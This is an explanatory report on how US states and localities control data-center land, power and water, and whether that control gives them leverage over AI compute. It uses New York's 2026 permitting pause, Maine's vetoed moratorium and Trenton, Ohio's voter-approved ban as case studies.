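# State and local control over data-center land, electricity and water, and whether it gives states leverage over AI computing power

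## What states and localities control when a data center is built

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Technology companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems there on specialized chips called accelerators, which provide computing power, or "compute". In the United States, states, counties and cities make most of the laws on where a data center may be built and how it gets electricity and water. The federal government regulates part of the electricity system and sets minimum environmental standards, but no federal permit applies to every project.

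Data centers now use enough electricity to make that division of authority a national issue. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) cites a Department of Energy estimate that they used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and a projection that they will use 9.5% to 15.3% in 2030. The Trump administration wants companies to build quickly. Thirty-eight states offer tax incentives for data centers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026), but opposition has grown in the places that would host them. In interviews for the Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026), several people said that complaints about noise or air pollution at particular sites had given way to blanket opposition over the previous six to twelve months.

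This authority gives states and localities leverage over compute if it lets them stop, delay or switch off compute, or put a price or conditions on it, in a way that its owner or user cannot easily avoid. Such leverage might reach even a federal executive that relies on AI. Whether they have it depends partly on who approves what.

Suppose a company wants to open a data center drawing 100 megawatts (MW) on private land (federal land has its own rules). This would be fairly small for AI, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, covers sites from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW). Several agencies would have to approve the project. According to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), nearly every project needs local development approvals, building and fire permits, and a workable plan for power, water and wastewater. Other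 reviews depend on the design, and many of them run at the same time.

### Land

A careful developer signs an option on the land and completes the purchase only after getting the zoning it needs. Zoning rests on the police power, a state's general authority to make laws for public health, safety and welfare. The Constitution leaves that power with the states, and the Supreme Court upheld zoning as a valid use of it in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926). Cities and counties can zone because their state has delegated that authority to them, and the state can take it back. Utah, for example, lets a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority exercise land-use authority in its project areas in place of the city or county.

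How easily a locality can refuse a data center depends on what its zoning code already allows on the parcel. In many places a data center is a "by-right" use. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, guidance from a research group critical of the industry, states that a by-right project gets automatic approval if it meets the zoning criteria, and the local government has no chance to attach conditions. City staff compare the plans with the code, and if the plans comply, even strong local opposition has little legal force.

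A locality has more control if its code makes data centers a conditional use. The developer must then apply to a zoning board, which can set requirements such as a noise limit or a wider setback from houses, and can deny the permit if the project fails the standards in the code. The permit's conditions still apply after the data center opens, and the local government can revoke the permit if the owner breaks them, according to *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers*, also from AI Now.

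A locality has the most freedom to decide when the parcel's zoning doesn't allow data centers at all, for example because it is zoned for farming. The developer then needs a rezoning, which is a change in local law that elected officials vote on after a public hearing. They can refuse for broad policy reasons, and courts usually defer to them.

Rezoning is slow even when it succeeds. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart of the Maryland sequence, lists 12 to 24 months for rezoning, 12 to 18 for the preliminary plan, 6 to 9 each for the site plan and the engineering plans, and 3 to 5 for grading and building permits. Done one after another, these stages take 39 to 65 months, and rezoning accounts for about a third of that time. A by-right project doesn't need rezoning, so it avoids both that delay and the vote.

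### Electricity

The developer also asks the local utility for service, often before it has the land. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can carry the new load. They can for most hours of the year, but Lawson and colleagues explain that they may fall short in the few hours of peak demand, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. If the study finds a risk to reliability in those hours, the developer waits until someone builds more capacity, and grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center.

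This process of study, agreement and construction is called interconnection, and it has no standard federal form for large customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), the utility usually does the study for sites that connect to local distribution lines, and the transmission provider generally does it for sites that connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines. Sites of several hundred megawatts typically connect to transmission lines, while a 100 MW site could connect to either.

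In principle, a utility can hardly ever refuse to serve a data center. States gave utilities monopolies over their territories early in the twentieth century, and in return the utilities must serve everyone and submit their rates to a regulator, usually the state utility commission. But there is still a lot of room to set terms for service. In Minnesota, a data center cannot connect until it has an approved interconnection agreement and an approved electric service agreement, according to Minnesota Business First Stop's *Minnesota Data Center Regulatory Guide*. Under special rules in Utah, projects that expect to reach 100 MW within five years can buy electricity from the existing utility or from a separate large-scale generation provider, and the commission reviews some of the contracts. A survey by the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) also found that Nebraska, Utah and Texas let utilities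 limit service in certain cases.

States can do all this because the Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between them and the federal government. Section 201, now in the U.S. Code as *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*, gives the federal government jurisdiction over the transmission and wholesale sale (sale for resale) of electricity in interstate commerce. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) exercises that jurisdiction. A data center consumes the electricity it buys, so its purchase is a retail sale, which states regulate. States also regulate power plants and local distribution lines, with some exceptions.

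Within its own field the federal power is complete. In a 1964 case the U.S. Supreme Court called federal jurisdiction over interstate wholesale sales "plenary" and declined to shrink it case by case according to how much a state's regulation affected the national interest. This limits what a state can do with prices. A retail rate includes the cost of wholesale power and of interstate transmission, and a state commission generally has to pass the federally approved transmission charges through. What it can decide is how to divide costs among customers and what contract a 100 MW customer must sign. (Most of Texas sits outside this arrangement, because its grid barely exchanges power with its neighbors and FERC's authority over wholesale sales does not extend there.)

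The core of the division between state and federal authority over electricity is well established. In a December 2025 order, FERC affirmed that states have exclusive authority over the specific terms of retail sales, the siting of power plants, the generation mix and transmission within a state, according to *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The dispute is over who governs the connection when a very large customer ties directly into interstate transmission lines.

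A developer can bypass the utility by building a power plant on the site, which is called on-site or behind-the-meter generation. A contract with a distant wind farm or nuclear plant doesn't achieve this, because the plant delivers its power onto the grid and the data center still draws from the grid. On-site generation replaces one set of state approvals with another. Minnesota requires a site permit for any power plant above 50 MW, and also a certificate of need if the plant is non-renewable, so a 100 MW gas plant would need both from the same commission that oversees the utilities. By contrast, the Connecticut survey lists Nevada, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Texas and Utah as states that have made off-grid or behind-the-meter supply easier, and some private arrangements in Utah involve the utility commission little or not at all.

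Most developers still need a utility because little of the planned on-site power is operating yet. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry database in which about a quarter of planned data center capacity would use on-site power, but only 2 GW, or 2.2% of the announced on-site power, was running by mid-2026.

### Water and wastewater

State law determines who may take water from a river or an aquifer. Eastern states traditionally give that right to people who own land beside the water, subject to reasonable use by their neighbors, and many have added permit systems. Most western states follow prior appropriation, under which the earliest user has the strongest claim and a newcomer takes what remains or buys an older right.

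If the 100 MW site drills its own wells, it is directly subject to this law. In Utah, the developer would apply to the State Engineer, who publishes the application and allows 20 days for protests. In Minnesota, the site would need an individual permit from the Department of Natural Resources, with figures for annual volume, seasonal pattern and peak demand.

Most projects instead connect to a city's or water district's pipes, so the state's water-rights office usually has no decision to make about the individual project. The water provider decides whether to supply it. The provider generally must serve customers inside its territory but has much more freedom to refuse to extend its mains outside it, and it may cite a lack of capacity in either case. Sometimes the provider itself needs state approval. For example, a Minnesota city may have to amend its own state permit before it can supply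 a large new customer.

A data center must also dispose of its used cooling water. If it sends the water to the city sewer, it must meet the sewer utility's requirements, which can include treating the water first. Discharging into a river requires a permit under the federal Clean Water Act, and in most states a state agency issues that permit under authority delegated by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Utah gives the public at least 30 days to comment on such a permit. Filling wetlands on the site would involve the Army Corps of Engineers. This is one of the few points at which a federal agency might decide directly on an otherwise ordinary project.

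Engineering can reduce a data center's dependence on water approval more easily than its dependence on other approvals. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, designs its current systems to accept cooling liquid at 45°C, which is warm enough in many climates for dry coolers to release the heat into the outside air. NVIDIA says an Arizona site may still need supplementary cooling for much of the year and chillers in the hottest conditions. A developer in a desert can therefore request less water but will probably need more power, and the utility decides whether to supply it.

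### Air permits and the right to open

Almost every large data center keeps diesel generators for power failures. Owners often size them to carry the whole site, which here would mean about 100 MW of diesel engines, though the largest AI sites increasingly install much less, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Engines on this scale usually need an air permit before construction starts. State or local agencies issue most of these permits under the federal Clean Air Act, through plans that EPA has approved.

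An agency can deny the permit if the equipment would break emission limits, and it can restrict how the owner runs the engines. Generators that run only in emergencies usually count as minor sources, which get lighter review. Virginia had over 660 data centers in late 2025. Its environmental agency listed 184 existing preconstruction air permits for them and 21 active applications, but only two projects had the fuller operating permit that the Act requires of major sources. Turbines that supply a site's main power run all the time, so they are less likely to qualify for the lighter review. In Utah, some projects must first monitor the air at the site, which can add about a year, and a contested permit takes even longer.

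A state has less independence here than in zoning. It can be stricter than EPA, but EPA writes the federal requirements and reviews the state's program.

Some states require a broader environmental review before all these permits. Minnesota's review neither approves nor rejects a project, but agencies there cannot issue their permits until it ends, so it can delay a project even when nobody objects. The final approvals are the building permit and, after inspections of wiring, fuel tanks, batteries and fire suppression, permission to occupy the building. These decisions are technical. An inspector who finds a fault can delay the opening until the owner fixes it, but cannot block a data center because the town does not want one.

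### From megawatts to chips

Utilities and regulators count in megawatts, and AI companies care about chips. The conversion is one division:

number of accelerators = site power / (power per accelerator, including its share of the server × facility overhead)

Facility overhead is the whole site's power draw divided by that of its AI servers. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, is a cabinet (or "rack") that holds 72 accelerators. NVIDIA's planning documents use a maximum of 227 kilowatts (kW) per rack, or 3.15 kW per accelerator, including its share of the rack's processors and networking.

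Epoch AI uses two factors for the overhead. The first, 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, such as the switches that link racks together; Epoch took it partly from the design of NVIDIA's previous generation. The other covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses at peak, and Epoch sets it at 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. For a big cloud company the product is about 1.37, so:

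100,000 kW / (3.15 kW × 1.37) ≈ 23,200 accelerators

That is about 320 racks. With the 1.4 factor, the answer falls to about 19,900. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's specification, lists up to 240 kW per rack, and with that figure the answer for the cloud company would be 21,900.

NVIDIA advertises 40,000 accelerators in 100 MW, or 2.5 kW each including all overhead. That is less than the maximum rated power of an accelerator and its share of the rack, even before other overhead is added. The figure assumes MaxLPS, a package that combines warmer cooling with software that moves power between racks, since they seldom all peak at once. NVIDIA puts the gain at up to 40%, which would raise 23,200 accelerators to about 32,500. The remaining increase to 40,000 presumably comes from lower overhead and from running chips below their top power setting. NVIDIA also says that training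 leaves less spare power than inference (running a finished model for users). A range of 20,000 to 40,000 accelerators seems fair, with the low end safer for a site that trains models.

By either count, 100 MW is a small share of the total. The 96 AI data centers Epoch counted had a combined capacity of 19.6 GW, about 200 times as much.

Better chips also provide more compute per megawatt. By the makers' figures for 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, one Rubin accelerator matches nearly nine H100s, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2022 and 2023. The 23,200 Rubin accelerators at this site would match about 205,000 H100s. If a state limits a site to 100 MW, the owner can still increase its compute by replacing the chips with newer ones.

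### Five kinds of leverage

The approvals above give states and localities five separate powers, and a government may have one without the others. The cases that follow, from New York to Tucson and Memphis, will be judged by which power the government held and whether the developer could easily avoid it.

| Power | What the government does | At the 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Refuses an approval that the project cannot do without | The county council votes down the rezoning |
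| Delaying | Makes the project wait | An environmental review runs long, or the state declares a moratorium, a temporary halt on permits |
| Pricing | Raises the cost of building or running | The utility commission approves a costlier rate for very large customers, or the legislature ends a tax break |
| Conditioning | Attaches duties to an approval | The air agency limits the hours that generators may run |
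| Switching off | Cuts supply or withdraws permission after the site has opened | The grid operator orders the site to cut its use in a shortage, or the city revokes a permit |

The first four apply mainly before the site opens, and the power to stop a project weakens early. Once a developer has obtained permits and spent money in reliance on them, it can acquire vested rights, which protect it from later changes in the law. States differ on how early that happens. A county that changes its zoning code after the foundation is poured has usually missed its best chance to restrict the project, although the utility commission can still change electricity rates, within the limits of any contract.

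Of the powers governments hold over data centers, shutting one down would most directly affect AI systems already in use, but it is also the power they have the least experience with. Several people interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists knew of no data center that had ever stopped operating or been formally decommissioned, so most of the enforcement terms localities have written remain theoretical. Cutting electricity during a grid emergency has a firmer legal basis, but the cut lasts only as long as the emergency, and a site with enough backup generation can keep running.

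All five controls are also blunt, because the bodies that exercise them do not ordinarily base their decisions on what the chips will compute, or for whom. A zoning board considers noise, traffic and neighborhood character, an air agency considers emissions, and a utility commission considers cost and reliability. A state that objected to one use of AI would have to act against the whole building, on grounds the relevant statute recognizes, and the developer could ask a court to overturn a refusal that the evidence did not support.

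## New York's statewide pause on large data centers

In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause large new data centers statewide. Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the pause by executive order, about six weeks after the legislature passed a broader bill that included a one-year halt. The bill was still unsigned on December 2, when *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that it was making its way to her desk.

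### From the bill to the order

Advocates of the Responsible Data Center Development Act asked for a three-year pause and accepted one year as a compromise, according to WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). The bill appeared in print on June 1, and both houses passed it on June 4, as the session was ending. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the votes as 102-39 in the Assembly and 44-16 in the Senate, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* puts the Senate vote at 43-17.

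Before the vote, Hochul suggested that decisions about data centers were better left to local governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban*. Her office later said the bill was complex and needed more work. On July 14 she signed Executive Order No. 62 instead. *Permitting Paused for Data Centers 50 Megawatts and Above* (2026), a client note from the law firm Phillips Lytle, describes the order as the result of discussions with the legislature, but the order did not satisfy the bill's supporters. French (2026) reported in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* that lawmakers were still pressing for a role two weeks later.

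Hochul could sign the bill, veto it, or sign it after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it in the next session, which is common in New York. *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, from the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a veto by the end of the year as likely. The legislature could override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each house, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members, and the bill passed both houses with more votes than that. But New York legislatures very rarely override a governor, and the current legislature's term ends on December 31. After a late December veto, the sponsors would probably have to start again with a new bill.

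### What the order stops

The order works through one agency, the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC). DEC must withhold any discretionary permit for building or expanding a data center of 50 MW or more (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). The order covers new applications and those that DEC had not yet found complete on July 14. A developer whose application was already complete can go ahead.

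DEC issues air permits for generators and turbines, and permits for large water withdrawals, discharges and work in protected wetlands. Most sites of this size would need a DEC permit for their backup generators alone. A developer cannot easily avoid the pause by leaving the words "data center" out of an application, because DEC may require any applicant to state in writing whether the project is a data center before it treats the application as complete.

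Zoning boards and building departments can keep working as usual during the pause, so developers can use the time to get local approvals. A project that already has its land, zoning and power contract could lose the full year, but one that still needs a rezoning, which took 12 to 24 months in the Maryland sequence, might lose no time.

MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the pause exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including quantum computing and biomedical work. The pause also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium of universities that is building shared computing for AI research. New York has therefore sorted data centers by purpose, which a zoning board or an air agency would not ordinarily do. But the exemptions only separate research from commerce and do not distinguish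 among commercial uses of AI.

The pause ends when the Department of Public Service (DPS), the staff agency of the state utility commission, finishes a generic environmental impact statement and its findings. A generic statement examines a whole class of projects instead of a single site. Lawyers disagree about whether the study has a fixed deadline. Kosek and Lee write that DPS must submit the final statement within 12 months, while Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) finds no fixed deadline in the order, only the governor's description of a process lasting about a year. A late study would prolong the pause on either reading.

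DPS must study how data centers affect the grid, water supply, air quality and host communities. It had 60 days to start the process, and it must take public comment and work with DEC on the statement, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). The study is part of a case the utility commission had already opened on how to connect large loads, so the commission could use the findings directly to set new connection terms.

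### How the bill differs

The New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026) would stop more projects than the order does and would leave behind permanent rules.

| | Executive Order 62 | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 MW or more | Peak demand of 20 MW or more |
| What stops | DEC's discretionary permits | Any DEC permit, certificate, registration, license or other approval |
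| Complete applications | Proceed | Stop, unless construction has begun |
| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, medical care, education, research | Manufacturing; research sites that a public research institution controls |
| End of the halt | When DPS finishes its study | One year after the bill takes effect |
| Who leads the study | DPS, working with DEC | DEC, consulting DPS, the health department and others |
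| Local permits | Continue | Continue |
| Permanent rules | None yet; DEC is to identify options | Electricity and water rates, renewable power, host benefits, labor standards |

A developer could put roughly 10,000 to 20,000 of NVIDIA's current accelerators in a 49 MW building and stay outside the order, based on the earlier conversion of 20,000 to 40,000 per 100 MW. The bill's threshold would allow fewer than half as many. The bill also counts facilities under common control at the same site as one data center, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a project.

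The bill would halt permits for 12 months but give DEC 18 months to finish its impact report, so the department could have to resume issuing permits six months before it had the report's recommendations. If Hochul signed the bill in December 2026, the halt would end in December 2027 and the report would be due in mid-2028. The order avoids this gap by tying the end of the pause to the study.

The report would cover much more than the order's study. DEC would have to count the state's data centers and active proposals, and examine their electricity and water use, farmland losses, noise up to half a mile away, electronic waste and public subsidies. The public would have 120 days to comment on a draft, and DEC would hold hearings in at least five regions.

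After the halt, large data centers would still face new conditions. The developer would have to hold and pay for a public hearing in a host community at least three months before DEC granted any approval. The developer would also have to prevent harm to local water supplies and fund measures for the host community, such as heat pumps and rooftop solar for residents. Builders of any data center of 5 MW or more would have to use American iron and steel, and either pay prevailing wages or have a union agreement.

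A statute would also be more durable, because repealing it would require both the legislature and the governor, while Hochul or a successor can withdraw an executive order at any time. A developer might also argue in court that a governor cannot suspend permit decisions that state law requires DEC to make, but that argument would be much weaker against a halt the legislature had enacted.

### Existing sites and projects in the queue

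Neither text shuts down operating data centers or cuts off their electricity. The order applies to an existing site only if the owner wants to expand and needs a new DEC permit. Kosek and Lee find nothing in the order that stops permit renewals for projects under construction, though they advise owners to confirm this with DEC.

The bill's permanent rules would affect existing sites more. Every data center of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. By June 2030, utilities would have to charge data centers of 20 MW or more under a separate rate class that covers the full cost of serving them. The order lets the state delay data centers, and the bill would also let it set prices and conditions, including for compute already in use.

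It is hard to tell how much future compute the pause affects. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order cites nearly 12 GW of large loads waiting to connect to the New York grid in May 2026, over 8 GW of which joined the queue in 2025. As recently as July 2025, the queue held 29 projects totaling about 6 GW, according to S&P Global. If developers built all 12 GW, it would equal about 60% of the combined capacity of the 96 AI data centers Epoch AI has counted.

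Not all of the 12 GW in the queue is for AI, because the queue includes other large customers, such as factories. Gadget Review's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year* reports 24 data center proposals totaling 9 GW, about three-quarters of the queue, but Gadget Review is a consumer technology site and the figure needs better support. Many proposals may also fail for lack of money or customers, and developers often look for power in several states at once. Some of the real projects would still be waiting for new power lines in July 2027 even without the order. New York has therefore probably delayed far less than 12 GW of compute.

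### Maine's veto

Maine nearly acted before New York. In April 2026 its legislature passed L.D. 307, which would have stopped state and municipal permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. A 13-member council would have studied the subject and reported by February 2027. The bill went further than either New York text because it also covered municipal permits.

Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed the moratorium bill on April 24. In her veto letter (Office of the Maine Governor, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" given the effects of large data centers on the environment and electricity rates elsewhere. She wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, a $550 million data center at a former paper mill in Jay. The mill had closed in 2023, and the town had worked on the plan for two years. The project already had a contract and several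 permits, and would reuse the mill's buildings, water and electrical equipment. She expected it to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026) quotes Seth Berry, director of the advocacy group Our Power, calling the concern about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse." Mills was running for the US Senate at the time, and Jay is in her home county. But her other actions are at least consistent with her stated reason. She promised a commission to study data centers, and on the same day she signed L.D. 713, which bars them from the state's business tax incentive programs, according to the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

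Supporters of Maine's moratorium bill were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override Governor Mills's veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). So a single project with local support was enough to defeat a statewide halt in a state with only nine data centers (Energy Connects, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). New York's order reduces the risk of a similar defeat by letting complete applications proceed.

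### From incentives to restrictions

Most states have not come close to a moratorium, but their legislatures have become much less welcoming to data centers. The best count is in Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026), an analysis for Tech Policy Press. Of the 308 data center bills from the previous few years that Bernard had reviewed in mid-2025, about 98 (32%) created or increased incentives. Of 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures, about 54 (11%) did so. Almost 90% of the 2026 bills tried to address or investigate problems that data centers cause.

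Bernard, who tracks the bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, made these classifications himself and marks many of his totals as approximate. The two sets cover different periods, and both include bills in Congress (43 in the newer set). Still, the number of incentive bills fell by almost half while the total number of bills grew by half, and small classification errors could hardly produce a change that large.

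Far fewer bills become law than are introduced. By the end of July 2026, states had adopted 47 of the newer set of bills, and Congress had adopted none. Sixteen of the 47 imposed new regulations, nine cut existing incentives, and twelve involved collecting data or commissioning a study. Only two increased incentives, both from April 2025.

Some governors have acted on incentives themselves. In Illinois, JB Pritzker ordered a state agency to pause its data center tax incentive program from July 1, after efforts to regulate the industry stalled in the legislature, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. Hochul was talking with lawmakers in July about ending New York's sales tax break and other subsidies, according to the Rockland County Business Journal, but that requires a new law. Ending a tax break makes it more expensive to build in that state, but companies can still compare offers from other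 states.

Bernard also found that objections to AI itself, though common among activists, are almost absent from state bills. Legislators mostly treat data centers as buildings that use electricity and water. That may help a law survive in court, because states have well-established authority over buildings, electricity and water. But it also means that few states have yet tried to use this authority to influence how companies or the federal government use AI.

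### Whether a pause is worth having

The practical argument for a pause is that regulators can set the terms before developers acquire vested rights and utilities build lines to serve them. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* adds that households could pay for power infrastructure built for data centers that never open.

Business groups and unions object to the economic effects of a pause. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told a local broadcaster that a statewide halt would signal that New York "is closed for business." The head of the New York State Pipe Trades Association worried about losing a year of construction work but did not object to the rest of the bill, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. His position suggests that at least some opponents object to the halt but not to permanent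 regulation. The Cato Institute, which favors free markets, has a different objection, that a ban above an arbitrary size does nothing about the underlying problems of energy policy.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoriums will not slow projects already underway or reduce demand for compute. This criticism is harder to dismiss because Brookings, a policy research institute, wants more regulation. The paper accepts that a pause can give communities time, and counts at least 100 localities that have adopted one, but says a pause achieves little unless governments use it to gather data, require disclosure and negotiate with companies. It also calls for binding protections for ratepayers in place of companies' voluntary pledges.

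As written, New York's measures address much of this. The order's pause lasts until the state finishes a study, and the bill contains the kind of ratepayer protection that Brookings recommends. Supporters can also argue that a pause gives developers a reason to accept oversight, because they want the pause to end. But a state could adopt the same rules without a pause, which weakens the case for one. New Jersey did something similar in July 2026, when Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three laws on electricity costs, including one that creates a separate rate-setting process for data centers. This account comes from readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release from advocates who wanted Hochul to follow New Jersey's example.

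Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues from the left that blocking data centers is a tempting shortcut that will not give the public control over how AI develops. Neither New York's order nor its bill would give the state a say over AI models or their uses. The federal moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez comes closer to meeting this objection, because it would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. It has gained little support, and opponents such as Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, say that a national halt would hand AI to China.

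A pause in one state also encourages developers to build elsewhere. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* argues for statewide pauses because a county's ban can push a project into the next county. A developer whom New York turns away can likewise try Pennsylvania or Ohio. New Yorkers worried about electricity bills may consider that a success, although power markets can pass some of the cost back to them. The pause does little for people hoping to restrain AI, because it mostly moves computing power to other states.

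That would change if many states acted together, and developers seem to fear this. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Long and Webb (2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*) that the industry was worried about the precedent, not New York itself. By mid-July, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, but only Maine's and New York's had passed both houses.

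## Local bans in Trenton, Ohio, and San Marcos, Texas

Cities and counties have acted faster than state legislatures. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction, usually to gain time to write development standards. Trenton, Ohio, and San Marcos, Texas, went further and adopted permanent bans. San Marcos did so before anyone had proposed a data center inside the city. In Trenton, a 250 MW project was already under construction when voters banned anything over 25 MW.

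### How Trenton approved a project and then banned it

Trenton is a city north of Cincinnati with about 8,200 registered voters. In 2025 it amended its zoning code to allow data centers in an industrial district, and the real estate company Prologis planned a four-building campus there called Project Mila. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) mentions reported links to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. By the earlier conversion, 250 MW could run about 50,000 to 100,000 of NVIDIA's current accelerators.

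Trenton officials backed the data center at nearly every step. In mid-October 2025, the city completed a $7.7 million deal with Prologis on 141 acres, according to Journal-News' *Trenton residents who oppose data center pack city council meeting* (2025). Three weeks later, residents filled the council chamber to oppose the plan at a meeting that ran over four hours. The city still issued a zoning certificate on December 16. The planning commission unanimously approved the site plan on March 30, 2026, according to WVXU's *Trenton commission approves plan for data center, moving project closer to construction* (2026). A neighbor appealed in April and lost in June, and Prologis says the city kept issuing permits in the meantime. In July, the council approved a 15-year, 75% property tax abatement on the buildings, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026).

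Opponents filed a petition on July 8 to write the 25 MW limit into the city charter, the city's basic law. In Ohio, only voters can amend a charter, so a later council could not repeal the limit by itself. The petition had 336 valid signatures, and the council rejected it, reasoning that it needed 820, or 10% of registered voters. Residents sued, and the company Prologis is using to build the campus joined the case on the council's side.

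In *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026), the Supreme Court of Ohio ordered the council to call a vote on a proposed data-center ban, and all seven justices agreed on the outcome. Under a 1996 precedent, the petition needed 128 signatures, equal to 10% of the ballots cast at the last municipal election. Two days after the order, the council put the measure on the November 3 ballot, according to WVXU's *Proposed Trenton data center ban will be on Nov. 3 ballot* (2026). The measure passed with about 80% of the vote.

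Ohio voters might not have been able to vote on the project's permits. The state's courts distinguish between legislative acts, which make new rules, and administrative acts, which apply existing ones. Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* (2026), about a similar dispute in the village of Ashville, explains that election boards may consider whether an act is administrative and therefore ineligible for a vote. A charter amendment avoids that obstacle because it is a new general rule, but a developer can argue that the new rule does not apply to approvals the city gave under the old one.

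### Prologis's lawsuit

On November 9 lawyers for the residents demanded that the city revoke the project's zoning certificate, and on November 12 Prologis sued the city in federal court. The company argues that the charter amendment is unconstitutional and cannot apply to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project" on which it has spent more than $42 million. The city has said it will defend the lawsuit and was still reviewing the residents' demand in mid-November. Construction has continued, according to *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026).

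The residents doubt that the city will defend the ban vigorously. On November 19 they asked to join the case, arguing that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*). They have good reason to worry, since the city made the land deal, granted the tax abatement and tried to keep the measure off the ballot. If it settled with Prologis on terms that exempted the project, residents who were not parties would have little power to object. The court had not ruled by the time they filed their motion.

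If Prologis wins on vested rights, it can finish this project, but the ban remains in force for everyone else. A successful constitutional claim could overturn the whole amendment. Developers usually argue that a ban is so arbitrary that it denies them due process, or that it takes their property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. A developer that wins only on the compensation claim may get money but no right to build. That payment could still defeat a ban in a small city, since $42 million is over $5,000 per registered voter in Trenton.

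Developers elsewhere have asked for much more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hexa Builders is seeking $300 million from Monroe Township, New Jersey, over the township's data center ban. The complaint has 20 counts, including equal protection and freedom of speech. The township moved the case to federal court and in July asked the judge to dismiss it. The free speech claim looks unlikely to succeed, but defending even a weak suit costs a township money.

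### Proving vested rights

The tests vary, but a court usually has to settle most of the following points.

1. The use was lawful when the developer applied. Trenton's 2025 zoning amendment should satisfy this for Prologis.
2. The government gave a valid approval. Prologis has a zoning certificate, an approved site plan and later permits. An approval that broke the city's own code might give no protection, which is why the residents are attacking the certificate.
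3. The developer spent substantial money in reliance on the approval. Courts often exclude the price of the land and anything spent before approval. Even if Prologis's $42 million includes the full $7.7 million for the land, about $34 million remains.
4. The developer acted in good faith. Money spent in a rush to beat an expected change in the law may not count. Prologis had told the state supreme court by August that it had already spent $38 million, according to the Herald-Star (2026), so it spent most of the money well before the vote.
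5. The new law would take away what the approval granted. The amendment prohibits construction above 25 MW, and the project is ten times that size.

Ohio law is fairly favorable to developers. In *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), the state supreme court held that an owner who applies for a building permit under the zoning then in force is entitled to the permit even if the city changes the zoning afterward. Prologis is well past the application stage. When residents filed their petition in July, the Cincinnati television station WCPO reported that the measure would not affect Project Mila because the city had already approved it, and that organizers wanted to prevent future projects. So Prologis probably has the better case, and the residents' later demand to revoke its certificate goes beyond what many voters may have expected from the measure.

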